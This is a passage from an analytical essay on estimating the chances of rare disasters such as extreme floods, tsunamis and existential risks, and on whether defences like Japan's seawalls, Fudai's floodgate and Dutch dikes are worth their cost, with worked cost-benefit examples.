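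The flood stayed below the envelope in 95.5% of the catchments. The July 2021 flood on the Ahr in western Germany, part of a disaster that killed almost 200 people, reached about 600 cubic metres per second. The envelope for the Ahr, based on rivers as far away as Romania and Bulgaria, was about 1,170 cubic metres per second.

The envelope is a plausible worst case with no probability attached, and it is often far too high. Fewer than 10% of the floods were between 75% and 150% of its value, though in nearly 5% of the catchments the flood exceeded it. Bertola and colleagues accept that building most flood defences to withstand the envelope generally can't be justified on cost-benefit grounds. They recommend using it to plan evacuations and to test the safety of very large dams.

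Forecasters can simulate winters that could have happened but didn't by running a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions. In *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate* (2017), Thompson and colleagues used well over a thousand such winters to study southeast England. They found a 7% chance each winter of at least one month wetter than any on record there. Across England and Wales, the chance of a new record in at least one region was 34%.

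A model's faults affect every winter it simulates, so simulating more winters doesn't remove them. Researchers can check that the simulated rainfall resembles real rainfall in ordinary years, but they can't do the same for rainfall heavier than any on record, which is what they most want to know about. A model too coarse to represent a thunderstorm, for example, will give poor estimates of the worst flash floods.

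American engineers have tried to avoid estimating probabilities for dams above cities by designing them for the *probable maximum precipitation*, traditionally defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible over an area in a given time. They estimate it by taking the largest storms on record in the region and calculating how much rain each would have dropped on the dam's catchment with the highest plausible amount of moisture. The result depends on which storms happened to occur and on what the analyst considers plausible. Federal estimates for most of the country east of the Rockies date from 1978.

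In *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), a National Academies committee recommended abandoning the idea of a physical maximum for rainfall. It proposed instead a depth that rainfall has an extremely low chance of exceeding in any year, given the climate of a stated period. In the long run, the committee wanted detailed weather models to provide the estimates. Each depth would then have a probability, which a cost-benefit analysis needs, but that probability would come from simulations like those of the English winters and have the same weakness.

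When a disaster needs several things to go wrong in sequence, analysts can use near misses to estimate its rate before one has happened. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates how likely each reactor fault it examines was to end in damage to the core, given what had already failed. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, workers found that acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The commission put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. Analysts can add such chances together, so ten near misses with a 1 in 100 chance each count as a tenth of an accident.

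These estimates still depend on a model of what the remaining safeguards would have done. They also leave out unnoticed near misses and any route to disaster that nobody has thought of.

When other methods fail, researchers can ask people for their estimates. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger and colleagues asked 169 people to estimate the chance that some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Some were experts on the risks and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting ordinary political and economic events. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 9%. For human extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

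Such exercises are useful for showing how much informed people disagree. But a forecaster's good record on questions that resolve within a year or two is weak evidence of skill at predicting events that may happen once in ten thousand years, and no one will ever be able to score enough of those forecasts to test that skill.

### When conditions change

All these methods except the last rely on the past, and the record-breaking formula explicitly assumes that conditions stay the same. *On the Role of Global Warming on the Statistics of Record-Breaking Temperatures* calculates that in a stable climate the number of records grows only with the logarithm of time, so a century of readings for one date at one place should contain about five record highs, counting the first year. One place could easily have seven by chance, so testing for a change in the climate requires readings from many places.

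Sometimes the correction is simple. If the sea at Hook of Holland rises by 76 cm and the storms stay the same, the exponential curve shifts up by 76 cm, and the sea passes every level ten times as often. The chance that it passes a dike's design level then rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

River floods are harder to estimate because warming can change storms and snowmelt as well as the average flow. Bertola and colleagues compared the upper limits of European floods in 1961–1990 and 1991–2020. The later limits tended to be slightly lower in three of the five regions studied, but not around the Mediterranean or the Atlantic. The researchers could not tell whether extreme floods were becoming more frequent. So few occur in 30 years that a real change could easily go unnoticed.

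A changing climate also makes the longest records less reliable. Adding five centuries of old floods reduces the error from a small sample, but it can introduce another error because the river may have behaved differently then. An analyst has to decide how much of one error to accept to reduce the other, and can't work that out from the data.

### When the calculation itself is wrong

A very small probability is only as good as the argument behind it. This is the point of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The full chance is

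*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

where *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound. Say the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The second term is then one in a million. The final estimate is a thousand times higher than the report's, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

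A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the top ones. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though such errors can kill. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

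The Dutch dikes fit this pattern. Van Dantzig calculated a chance of failure of about 8 in a million a year, assuming that dikes fail only when water comes over the top. He could have allowed a 1% chance that they could also fail in other ways, and would do so once in 100 years, as many river dikes turned out to. If he had, his total would have been about 1 in 9,000 a year, with nearly all of the risk coming from that 1% chance.

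When the estimated chance of a disaster is already close to zero, correcting nearly any error will raise it, because the estimate has almost no room to fall. Correcting a moderate estimate may raise or lower it.

A more serious difficulty is estimating *P*(*X* | not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Engineers assessing a dike can look at how often other dikes have failed, but there may be no comparable record for a catastrophe without precedent. Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some critics feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. They supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if it was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold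 to assume this without a substantive argument, but conceded that we have very little idea what the probability is. Someone who estimates it at one in a billion will calculate a negligible risk.

The formula is therefore better for exposing false precision than for producing a new estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper, reports that a physicist who had worked on the collider's safety spoke of a chance of disaster below 10^−40. No human argument is nearly reliable enough to support a number that small, even if the collider is perfectly safe.

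Independent arguments make an estimate more reliable than extra precision does. The collider's defenders argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that the survival of dense stars under natural bombardment ruled out the remaining dangerous kinds. The Earth would be in danger only if all three arguments failed. A town can similarly estimate its 1,000-year flood separately from river gauges, old flood deposits and simulated rainfall. If the estimates agree, the town can trust them more, provided that the methods don't share a mistake.

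### Do survivors see too few catastrophes?

The safety case for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York, relied partly on the fact that natural particles had been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them. The collider had run for five years before anyone noticed a gap in this argument. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, objected that observers can only ever find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is. They estimated the risk from the ages of planets instead. If such disasters were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late, so they still concluded that the risk was tiny.

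In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) extended the objection to asteroids, giant volcanic eruptions and nearby exploding stars. In their example, a giant eruption has a 1 in 2 chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving it. Half of all histories have no eruption, and another 5% have one that people survive. Survivors therefore find an eruption in only 5 out of 55 histories, or 1 in 11, so the true chance is 5.5 times what they would estimate from their record. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues argued that we should have no confidence in estimates based on the historical record.

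This argument doesn't apply to river floods, which leave plenty of people to record them. It matters less for asteroids now that astronomers can count them directly. But if it is right, a long history without a giant catastrophe is only weak evidence that one is unlikely.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that having survived does not lead people to underestimate the chance of eruptions. Survivors do see fewer eruptions than the true chance would lead them to expect, but their long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel.

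The cancellation is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. Compare a world where the true chance is 1 in 2 per period with one where it is 1 in 11:

| | True chance 1 in 2 | True chance 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% |

The original worry comes from the middle row. Among survivors, a single eruption is about four times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safer one. But humanity would hardly ever survive 11 periods in the dangerous world. When we account for both facts, the evidence is about 72 times as likely in the safer world, and the best estimate of the chance is 1 in 11, the frequency in the record.

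Thomas also imagines a Martian who was never in danger and studies the Earth's history from a distance. She could have found that everyone on Earth was dead, so she can count their survival as evidence. The people on Earth know all the same facts about eruptions, and it is hard to see why they should reach a different answer merely because they are the ones who survived.

Thomas acknowledges a dispute about how to reason when an event affects how many observers there are, and some positions in that dispute would change the result. His argument still seems the stronger one. If he is right, humanity's long survival is evidence that natural extinction is unlikely.

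How much we can learn from humanity's survival depends on the hazard. Thomas reworks a 2019 calculation by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, which treats natural extinction as equally likely every year. Surviving for 200,000 years is about a million times more likely if the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 100 million than if it is 1 in 14,000. Our survival is therefore strong evidence against a high natural risk, but we can't use it to distinguish a risk of 1 in a million from 1 in 100 million, since humanity would probably have survived either way. It is also evidence only about hazards that were present for the whole period. Nuclear weapons have existed for less than a century, so by the formula at the start of this section, even a perfect record so far would leave a considerable chance of a worse disaster.

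## What happened when real defences met something worse than they were built for?

Some defences have already faced events worse than they were built for. *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) compares the harm done by 45 pairs of floods or droughts that struck the same area, on average 16 years apart. Harm included financial losses, disruption, damage to health and, for floods, deaths. In 80% of the pairs, people had become less vulnerable by the second event, because communities tend to improve their warnings and defences after a disaster.

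In 18 of the pairs the second event was the larger one. Harm rose in 11 of these and fell in only two:

| Second event | Pairs | Harm rose | Little change | Harm fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat larger | 11 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Much larger | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Kreibich and colleagues call the seven much larger events "unprecedented", meaning that local people had probably never experienced anything like them. In Malmö, Sweden, a rainstorm with a return period of about 24 years caused €6 million of damage. A few years later, a storm with a return period of about 135 years overwhelmed the sewers and caused €66 million of damage. Cape Town added a new dam to its water supply after a two-year drought, but the next drought lasted four years and nearly emptied the reservoirs.

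These are small numbers. Even if much larger events were no more likely than somewhat larger ones to increase the harm, chance would produce a split at least this lopsided about 11% of the time. The researchers also had to score many of the changes by judgement. And rising harm does not mean the defences were useless, because a bigger flood would have done more damage without them too. To calculate the benefit of a defence, we need to know how much harm the second event would have done without it, and we can't learn that by comparing two events.

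### Two successes and what they cost

The two places where harm fell had both spent heavily:

| | Barcelona | Danube in Germany and Austria |
|---|---|---|
| First event | 1995: 38 mm of rain in 4 hours | 2002: peak flow of 7,700 m³ per second |
| Second event | 2018: 45 mm of rain in 21 hours | 2013: peak flow of 10,100 m³ per second |
| Losses | €33.6m, then €3.5m | €4bn, then €2.32bn |
| Spending in between | €136m | €3.6bn |

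Barcelona enlarged its drainage system and installed rain gauges and controls that manage the water during a storm. Germany and Austria combined flood works with new building codes, better forecasts and warnings that reached far more people.

The Danube is a more convincing case than Barcelona. Barcelona's second storm brought more rain, but it fell over a period five times as long. Sewers overflow when rain falls faster than they can carry it away, so the second storm may have been easier to handle, unless most of its rain came in short bursts.

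Neither programme paid for itself in a single event. On the Danube, losses fell by about €1.7 billion, less than half of the €3.6 billion the two countries had spent. At a discount rate of 3%, and ignoring upkeep, that spending is worthwhile if it prevents an average of €108 million of losses a year, or €1.7 billion about once every 16 years. Barcelona would need to save €30 million about once every seven years. Both programmes would probably be worthwhile even if they made these savings somewhat less often, since the works also prevent damage in smaller floods, and the 2013 flood would presumably have done more than €4 billion of damage if the Danube had been unprepared.

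### The 2011 tsunami

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off northeast Japan sent a tsunami over most of the region's seawalls and left 18,440 people dead or missing. *Lessons Learned from the 2011 Great East Japan Tsunami* (Suppasri, Shuto and colleagues, 2013) reports that forecasters had previously put the chance of a magnitude 7.5 to 8.0 earthquake off Miyagi prefecture within 30 years at 99%. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake releases about 30 times as much energy as a magnitude 8.0 one, so the region had prepared for a much smaller disaster.

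Towns along the coast had based their defences on different past tsunamis:

| Place | Tsunami that shaped the defence | Height of defence | Height of the 2011 tsunami | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minamisanriku | 1960 | 4.6 m | Over 15 m | 95% of the town destroyed, about 1,000 people dead or missing |
| Taro | 1933 | About 10 m | 16–17 m | 979 buildings destroyed, 166 people dead |
| Fudai | 1896 | 15.5 m | 17–20 m | No homes swept away, at most one person dead |

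The tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 killed 439 people in Fudai, a village of about 3,000. Planners wanted to build a floodgate of the usual height, about 10 m. Iwate Prefecture's *Combining hard and soft countermeasures* credits the mayor, Kotaku Wamura, with getting the planned height increased to 15.5 m despite complaints that this was excessive. The gate took twelve years to build and cost 3.56 billion yen, which the prefecture and the central government paid. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A visionary mayor saved town in Japan* reports that even an official who helped oversee the work wondered whether the village needed anything so big. In 2011 the tsunami came over the gate but went only a few hundred metres further.

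The village's position also helped. The gate stands between two mountainsides, so it needed to be only 205 m long. On the day of the tsunami, some of its smaller panels jammed and a firefighter had to run down and close them by hand. Suppasri and colleagues report more than 70 tsunami casualties among firefighters who were closing gates in the three worst-hit prefectures. An appraisal of a floodgate could easily leave out such casualties.

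When 10 m was normal, Wamura insisted on building for the worst tsunami that the village already knew about. He did not foresee one larger than any on record. Iwate Tabi's *Fudai Sluice Gate*, a page for tourists, gives the design wave as a 15 m tsunami like the one in 1896.

This was a good bet even without hindsight. The gate cost a little over $30 million in 2011 dollars, or about $43 million today, which at 3% is equivalent to $1.3 million a year. Suppose that a wave too high for a 10 m gate would kill 100 villagers, about 3% of them, and that the higher gate would save them all. At the American value of $14.2 million per life, the gate would pay for itself if such a wave had a yearly chance of at least 1 in 1,100. This calculation attributes the gate's entire cost to its extra height and ignores property damage. A wave that high had come as recently as 1896, so the chance was probably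 well above 1 in 1,100.

But we can't tell much from Fudai's success about whether tall defences are worth building elsewhere. If 100 villages on separate coasts each built a gate against a wave with a yearly chance of 1 in 500, about five would need it within 27 years, the time between the completion of Fudai's gate and the tsunami. Journalists would visit those five, while the other 95 gates would go unnoticed or look like a waste of money. To judge the policy, we would have to compare the losses prevented in the five villages with the cost of all 100 gates.

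### Taro's walls

Taro had an even worse history than Fudai. The 1896 tsunami killed 83% of its people, and the 1933 tsunami killed 32%. The town began building a seawall in 1934 and eventually had 2.4 km of walls, known as the Great Wall of Japan. Suppasri and colleagues report that the designers considered only the 1933 tsunami, which was about 10 m high there. The 1896 tsunami had reached 14.6 m.

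Taro's walls were too low even for the wave that struck the town in 1896, 38 years before construction began. *Imagining Disasters in the Era of Climate Change* (Matanle, Littler and Slay, 2019) gives the official height of the 2011 wave there as 15.75 m, only about a metre more than in 1896. So Taro is a poor example of a town that nobody could have protected because the disaster was unimaginable.

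The oldest wall survived, but water poured over it. A newer section collapsed. It had weak foundations near a river and poor connections between its parts, and the water rushing down its landward side scoured away the ground beneath it. Matanle and colleagues think the collapse probably released a surge, as a bursting dam does.

The tsunami killed 3.9% of the town's population in 2011, a far smaller share than in 1896 or 1933, and the walls may be part of the reason. But the town had also gained a warning system, evacuation routes, stronger buildings and many houses on higher ground. It also helped that the 2011 earthquake shook people violently in the middle of the afternoon. The 1896 earthquake was so gentle that many residents saw no reason to flee, and the 1933 tsunami came in the middle of the night.

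The walls may also have contributed to some deaths. The first official warning for the prefecture was of a tsunami of 3 m or more, which sounded harmless to people behind a 10 m wall. Officials did not raise it to 10 m or more until 44 minutes after the earthquake. A hotel owner who filmed the wave from an upper floor described people milling about behind the walls, which hid the sea from them.

### Did Kamaishi's breakwater help?

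The city of Kamaishi had a breakwater across the mouth of its bay, in water 63 m deep, that took three decades to build and cost nearly $1.6 billion. According to The New York Times' *Japan Revives a Sea Barrier That Failed to Hold* (2011), it "largely crumpled" under the first wave of the 2011 tsunami and left the city defenceless. The article adds that waves deflected by the breakwater were strongly suspected of worsening the flooding in communities to the north.

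Japan's Port and Airport Research Institute reached a much more favourable conclusion by simulating the tsunami with and without the breakwater. Suppasri and colleagues give its results:

| | Without the breakwater | With the breakwater |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the tsunami at the shore | 13.7 m | 8.0 m |
| Highest ground the water reached | 20.2 m | 10.0 m |
| Time before the city flooded | 28 minutes | 36 minutes |

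The breakwater broke. The water was about 8 m higher on the sea side than on the city side, and the current through the narrow gaps between the concrete blocks eroded the rock foundation until about 70% of the blocks were gone. But it broke slowly enough to hold back a lot of water first.

Two other studies support part of this account. *Damage in Ports due to the 2011 off the Pacific Coast* (Tomita, Arikawa and Asai, 2013) found that damaged breakwaters and seawalls still reduced the tsunami's effects behind them. *Investigation of Hydrodynamic Parameters and the Effects of Breakwaters* (Ozer Sozdinler, Yalciner and colleagues, 2015) calculated that an intact breakwater lowered water levels in Kamaishi, and that a damaged one did so to some extent. The results for water speed were less favourable, because the breakwater concentrated the flow through its openings.

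The breakwater therefore probably did help the city, and "defenceless" is too strong. The simulations don't show whether it was worth $1.6 billion. At 3%, that sum is equivalent to $48 million a year. To justify it, the breakwater would have to prevent $4.8 billion of losses per tsunami if one like this came once a century, or $24 billion if one came every 500 years. Any damage it caused further up the coast would reduce its benefit.

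### What the statistics show about seawalls

Towns differ in too many ways for us to isolate the effect of their walls by comparing them one by one. Nateghi, Bricker and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Seawalls and Coastal Forests*, combined records from towns and cities in two prefectures for the tsunamis of 1896, 1933, 1960 and 2011. They trained several types of statistical model to predict the shares of homes destroyed and people killed, and chose the type that predicted best on data not used to train it. They then varied the seawall height in the model while averaging over the other variables.

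Predicted damage was highest where walls were about 5 m tall and fell as walls got taller than that. Deaths followed a similar but weaker pattern. Nateghi and colleagues concluded that tall walls had protected people, while low ones seemed to have encouraged building in dangerous places.

The study's claim that its data could "end the debate" is too confident. Only six of the places had seawalls in 1960 and none had them earlier, so nearly all the evidence about walls comes from a single tsunami. The model also predicted deaths rather badly. The study did not observe people moving in behind low walls. Towns with a lot of low-lying housing may instead have been more likely to get 5 m walls, which would produce the same pattern.

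In *The physical and social determinants of mortality in the 3.11 tsunami*, Aldrich and Sawada (2015) studied 133 municipalities and found that death rates depended on the height of the tsunami, local support for Japan's long-ruling party, and social capital (roughly, the ties and trust between neighbours). Nateghi and colleagues report that the study found seawalls made no difference to death rates.

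The two studies measured death rates differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Nateghi and colleagues divided deaths by the whole population of a municipality, and they say that Aldrich and Sawada divided them by the population of the flooded area. Suppose a wall keeps half of a town dry and halves the number of deaths. The death rate falls by half for the whole town but stays the same in the flooded area, so the wall seems to have had no effect by the second measure.

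There is more direct evidence that seawalls made people slower to leave. In *Effect of seawalls on tsunami evacuation departure*, Troncoso Parady, Tran and Gilmour (2018) analysed a survey of survivors and found that people were 30% less likely to evacuate promptly when the local seawall was higher than the tsunami in the latest forecast. The survey could not include anyone who stayed too long and died, so the true effect may be larger. A tall wall is dangerous when the forecast is too low, because the two together make staying seem safe.

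### The new walls at Otsuchi

After the disaster, Japan began building almost 400 km of new seawalls at an estimated cost of $6.8 billion. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Disaster Mitigation Infrastructure*, Burnett, Wada and colleagues (2016) examined the walls planned for Otsuchi, a town that had lost 1,284 people, nearly a tenth of its population. They put the cost at about $100 million and concluded that the walls would pay for themselves if they cut the damage by at least half, even on a low estimate of the damage.

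Their formula for the present value of the benefit comes to

*L* × (1/*τ*) / (*r* + 1/*τ*) × (1 − e^(−(*r* + 1/*τ*)*T*))

where *L* is the loss that the walls would prevent in a tsunami, *τ* is the average number of years between tsunamis, *r* is the discount rate and *T* is the number of years the calculation covers. It counts only the first tsunami to strike in that time. They used 3% for *r*, and their results imply that *T* was 30 years.

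To find *τ*, they used an official estimate of a 30% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8.6 to 9.0 off eastern Japan within 30 years. Setting 1 − e^(−30/*τ*) equal to 0.3 gives a *τ* of 84 years. But for *L* they used the losses from 2011, which was a much rarer disaster. Tsimopoulou, Jonkman and colleagues (2013), in *A multi-layered safety perspective on the tsunami disaster in Tohoku, Japan*, cite a return period of 500 to 1,000 years.

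The difference is enough to reverse the result. Suppose, in the middle of Burnett and colleagues' range, that another such tsunami would do $3 billion of damage in Otsuchi and that the walls would prevent half of it:

| Average time between tsunamis | Benefit over 30 years | Benefit over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 84 years | $305m | $420m |
| 500 years | $58m | $90m |
| 1,000 years | $29m | $46m |

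Over 30 years, the benefit falls by a factor of five to ten. Comparing only how often the tsunamis come gives a factor of six to twelve. For tsunamis with a return period of 500 years or more, walls that cost $100 million do not pay for themselves on these figures, even if they last a century.

The $3 billion is probably too high as well. Burnett and colleagues assigned Otsuchi 1% of the national losses based on its share of the flooded land, which was actually 0.77%. The national losses also included earthquake damage, which a seawall would not prevent.

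The case for the walls may also be stronger than the calculation suggests. It leaves out the smaller tsunamis that the walls would stop, and a return period of 500 to 1,000 years may be too long for this stretch of coast, since the 1896 wave at Taro, in the same prefecture, was nearly as high as the 2011 one.

The largest omission is deaths. With each life saved valued at $14.2 million and added to the $1.5 billion of property saved, the walls would break even over 30 years if they prevented 77 deaths in a 500-year tsunami, or 255 in a 1,000-year one. Those are 6% and 20% of the number who died in 2011, which sounds achievable. But Otsuchi is also moving residents to new sites and raising the ground in its central district by two metres, so the walls should have fewer people left to save. They may well be worth building, but finding out would require an estimate of how many deaths they would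 prevent after the move.

Burnett and colleagues also suggested planting a belt of pine trees for about $1.6 million, if trees proved as effective as concrete. They probably wouldn't be in a large tsunami. Suppasri and colleagues report that coastal forests generally withstand tsunamis of up to 3 to 5 m. In the city of Rikuzentakata, a wave nearly 20 m high left one of about 70,000 pines along the shore standing and turned the rest into floating debris.

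### The levee effect

In 1945 the American geographer Gilbert White described how flood works encourage people to build on the land behind them, because it now seems safe. *A flood damage allowance framework for coastal protection with deep uncertainty* (2019) explains that this *levee effect* can increase residual risk over time. The wall stops ordinary floods, but there is then far more behind it for a flood above its design level to destroy.

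It is hard to measure how strong the effect is. Taro added its later walls in the 1970s to protect a growing population, so some of the growth came before them. By 2011 the town had 55% more people than in 1933, but it had lost more than half its population since the 1960s, and many of its newer buildings stood on higher ground. To find out what the walls contributed, we would need to know how Taro would have grown without them.

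In *Hard-adaptive measures can increase vulnerability to storm surge and tsunami hazards*, Logan, Guikema and Bricker (2018) linked a model of tsunamis to a model of where people build, and found that seawalls and similar defences can make a place more vulnerable over time. This shows that the effect could be large enough to matter, but its size in a model depends on how strongly the modellers assume people respond to a wall.

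In the town from the first section, the $20 million low wall saves $1 million a year by stopping the smaller flood. It does nothing about the larger one, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and would do $1 billion of damage. Suppose the wall attracts enough building to increase the value of the property behind it by half. The larger flood would then do $1.5 billion of damage, which adds $0.5 million to the expected annual damage. The wall's net saving falls to $0.5 million a year, worth $16.7 million at a 3% discount rate, which is less than the $20 million it cost.

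The right comparison is between a future with the wall and the buildings it attracts, and a future with neither, because those buildings would not be in the smaller flood's way if the town had never built the wall. Counting them in both futures could reverse the result. With 50% more property, the smaller flood would do $150 million of damage, so the wall would seem to prevent $1.5 million of damage a year and return 2.5 times its cost.

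People move behind a wall because flat land near a river is convenient, and that convenience counts as a benefit of the wall. If buyers understood the remaining risk and bore all of it themselves, they would move there only when the convenience was worth more to them than the expected loss, and the levee effect would be no reason to reject the wall. But many buyers don't know the risk, and governments often compensate them after a flood, so the rest of the country pays for part of their decision.

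The effect also strengthens the case for building higher. Raising the town's wall to stop the larger flood originally returned only 0.83 times its cost, but once that flood threatens $1.5 billion of property, the same work returns 1.25 times. The town can therefore approve two stages that each looked worthwhile at the time, without asking at the start whether it wanted so many people to depend on a wall.

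A town can limit the effect by controlling what people build. Taro's reconstruction plan reserves the low-lying centre for parks, shops, a solar farm and the fishing industry, and puts new housing on hillsides or raised ground.

### Walls that overflow without breaking

A defence is worth more if it fails gradually. Once a seawall has gone, it can't resist the second and third waves of a tsunami. The 2011 tsunami damaged or destroyed some 190 km of the roughly 300 km of seawall in Japan's three worst-hit prefectures. Government surveys cited by Suppasri and colleagues found little damage where less than a metre of water had flowed over the top, and complete destruction where the overflow was more than 3 to 4 m deep.

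Suppose the town's low wall would collapse in the larger flood, but engineers could strengthen its landward side so that it survived water flowing over it. If this reduced the damage by 30%, it would save $300 million in a flood that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, or an average of $0.3 million a year. At a 3% discount rate, those savings are worth $10 million. The town should spend up to that much to strengthen the wall, even though spending $40 million on extra height was a mistake. The Delta Committee had counted on Dutch dikes surviving in much the same way.

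Japan adopted this approach after 2011. As Matanle and colleagues describe it, officials now divide tsunamis into two levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How often | Every 50–60 to 150–160 years | Every few hundred to few thousand years |
| Depth of flooding | Less than 7–10 m | More than 10 m |
| What the wall should do | Keep the water out | Let water over the top but stay standing |
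| What people should do | Rely on the wall to protect the town | Evacuate |

The new walls slope on both sides so that overflowing water does less damage to their foundations. The slopes take up a lot of land. A wall 10 m high with a flat top 3 m across is 43 m wide at its base. Taro's main new wall will be 14.7 m high, lower than the 2011 tsunami, and its planners assume that a similar tsunami would flow over it.

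The rule is a sensible response to how the old walls failed, but it sets a wall's height mainly by how often tsunamis come. A wall in front of a city and a wall in front of a few boatsheds can have the same design level, even though the first prevents far more damage for the money. The Dutch plan to make every dike ten times safer had the same fault. Japan does allow some local flexibility. Residents of Akahama, a district of Otsuchi, chose to keep their seawall at its old height of 6.4 m and move their homes uphill, partly to preserve the view.

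The walls should last 80 to 100 years, and the sea will rise in that time. Matanle and colleagues searched 181 reconstruction plans and found none that treated sea-level rise as an additional hazard for the tsunami defences. By the end of the century, a Level 1 tsunami may therefore flow over a wall designed to stop one at today's sea level.

### When is a second layer worth the money?

Dutch engineers describe walls, land-use planning and evacuation as layers of safety. The first layer keeps water out. The second reduces the damage if water gets in, for example by putting hospitals on high ground or strengthening buildings. The third consists of warnings, evacuation and rescue. Tsimopoulou and colleagues proposed choosing between them by minimising the total cost,

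*C*₁ + *C*₂ + *C*₃ + Σ *P*(*i*) × *D*(*i*)

where the three *C*s are what the community spends on each layer, *P*(*i*) is the probability of each possible disaster and *D*(*i*) is the damage it would do with all three layers in place. This is van Dantzig's calculation with more kinds of protection to choose from.

The layers partly replace one another, so the community has to choose them together. The safer the dike, the less often anyone needs the evacuation plan. Suppose an evacuation plan works in half of all floods and saves 400 people when it does, an average of 200 lives per flood. Behind a dike with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, the plan saves an average of 0.2 lives a year, which is worth €1.4 million at the Dutch figure of €7 million per life. Behind a dike with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each year, the same plan is worth €14,000 a year.

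An evacuation plan is worth funding if it costs less than the losses it prevents, a test that follows from Tsimopoulou and colleagues' formula for total cost. They also offered a shortcut that gives a different answer. Under the shortcut, investing in the plan will not pay off if the evacuation is more likely to fail when people need it than the dike is to fail. The shortcut is wrong because it compares a chance per flood with a chance per year. In this example, the plan fails half the time and the dike has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year, so the shortcut would rule out a plan worth €1.4 million a year however little it cost.

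How well evacuation works depends on how much time people have. New Orleans had about 48 hours before Hurricane Katrina, and Dutch planners expect about the same before a major flood. Some people in northeast Japan had less than 30 minutes before the 2011 tsunami. High ground was close on the steep northern part of the coast, but the water rose up to 20 m and flooded many of the buildings that people had been told to flee to. The tsunami killed 2.15% of the population there, compared with 0.32% on the plains further south.

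Tsimopoulou and colleagues thought that, because people had so little time to escape, moving or strengthening buildings could be much more reliable than evacuation. But a town can rarely afford to move houses that are still standing, and rebuilding elsewhere is cheapest just after a disaster has destroyed them.

For floods that come with more warning, *The Hidden Value of Soft Infrastructure for Urban Flood Adaptation* (2026) provides some evidence of what each layer achieves by comparing flood losses across American communities. Levees reduced losses most in metropolitan areas, by up to $20,000 per insurance policyholder. Flood warnings and individual advice to householders on protecting their property were the most effective measures that involved no government construction. A levee costs far more than an advice service, so its larger saving does not necessarily make it the better investment.

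In a preprint on Japan, Aldrich (2023) went further and argued that money for libraries, parks and community centres would save more lives in a disaster than the same money spent on seawalls. After he adjusted for other differences, places with more of these facilities did have lower death rates among the most vulnerable people. But neighbours in a town with a busy community centre may have checked on each other anyway, in which case building a centre somewhere else would save fewer lives than the comparison suggests. A community centre also can't keep homes from flooding. Its main value, like that of an evacuation plan, would be that it might help people get away from a wave that no affordable wall could stop.

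## What do published returns of four, six or thirty-three to one measure?

Advocates of disaster defences usually quote an average return over many projects, such as the claim that every dollar spent on preparation saves six, rather than the return on a single wall or gate. The best-known averages range from about 4 to 1 up to 35 to 1. They differ so much mainly because the people who calculated them counted different things and assumed different frequencies of disaster.

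### Six to one for American grants

The 6 to 1 ratio comes from the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019). Researchers for the institute examined 23 years of federal grants for protecting buildings from floods, wind, earthquakes and wildfires. They estimated that the protective work, which cost $27.4 billion, would eventually prevent $157.9 billion of losses, or $5.76 for every dollar spent.

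Nobody has observed most of these savings, because they lie up to 75 years ahead. The researchers took a sample of projects and modelled the losses with and without the work. Most of the projects were fairly small, such as buying and demolishing houses that often flood, fitting storm shutters, building tornado shelters and bracing buildings against earthquakes. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Data Highlight State-by-State Benefits of Federal Natural Disaster Mitigation Grants* (2019) notes that the figure excludes anything that federal agencies build themselves, such as the Army Corps of Engineers' flood-control works. We can therefore infer little from it about big levees.

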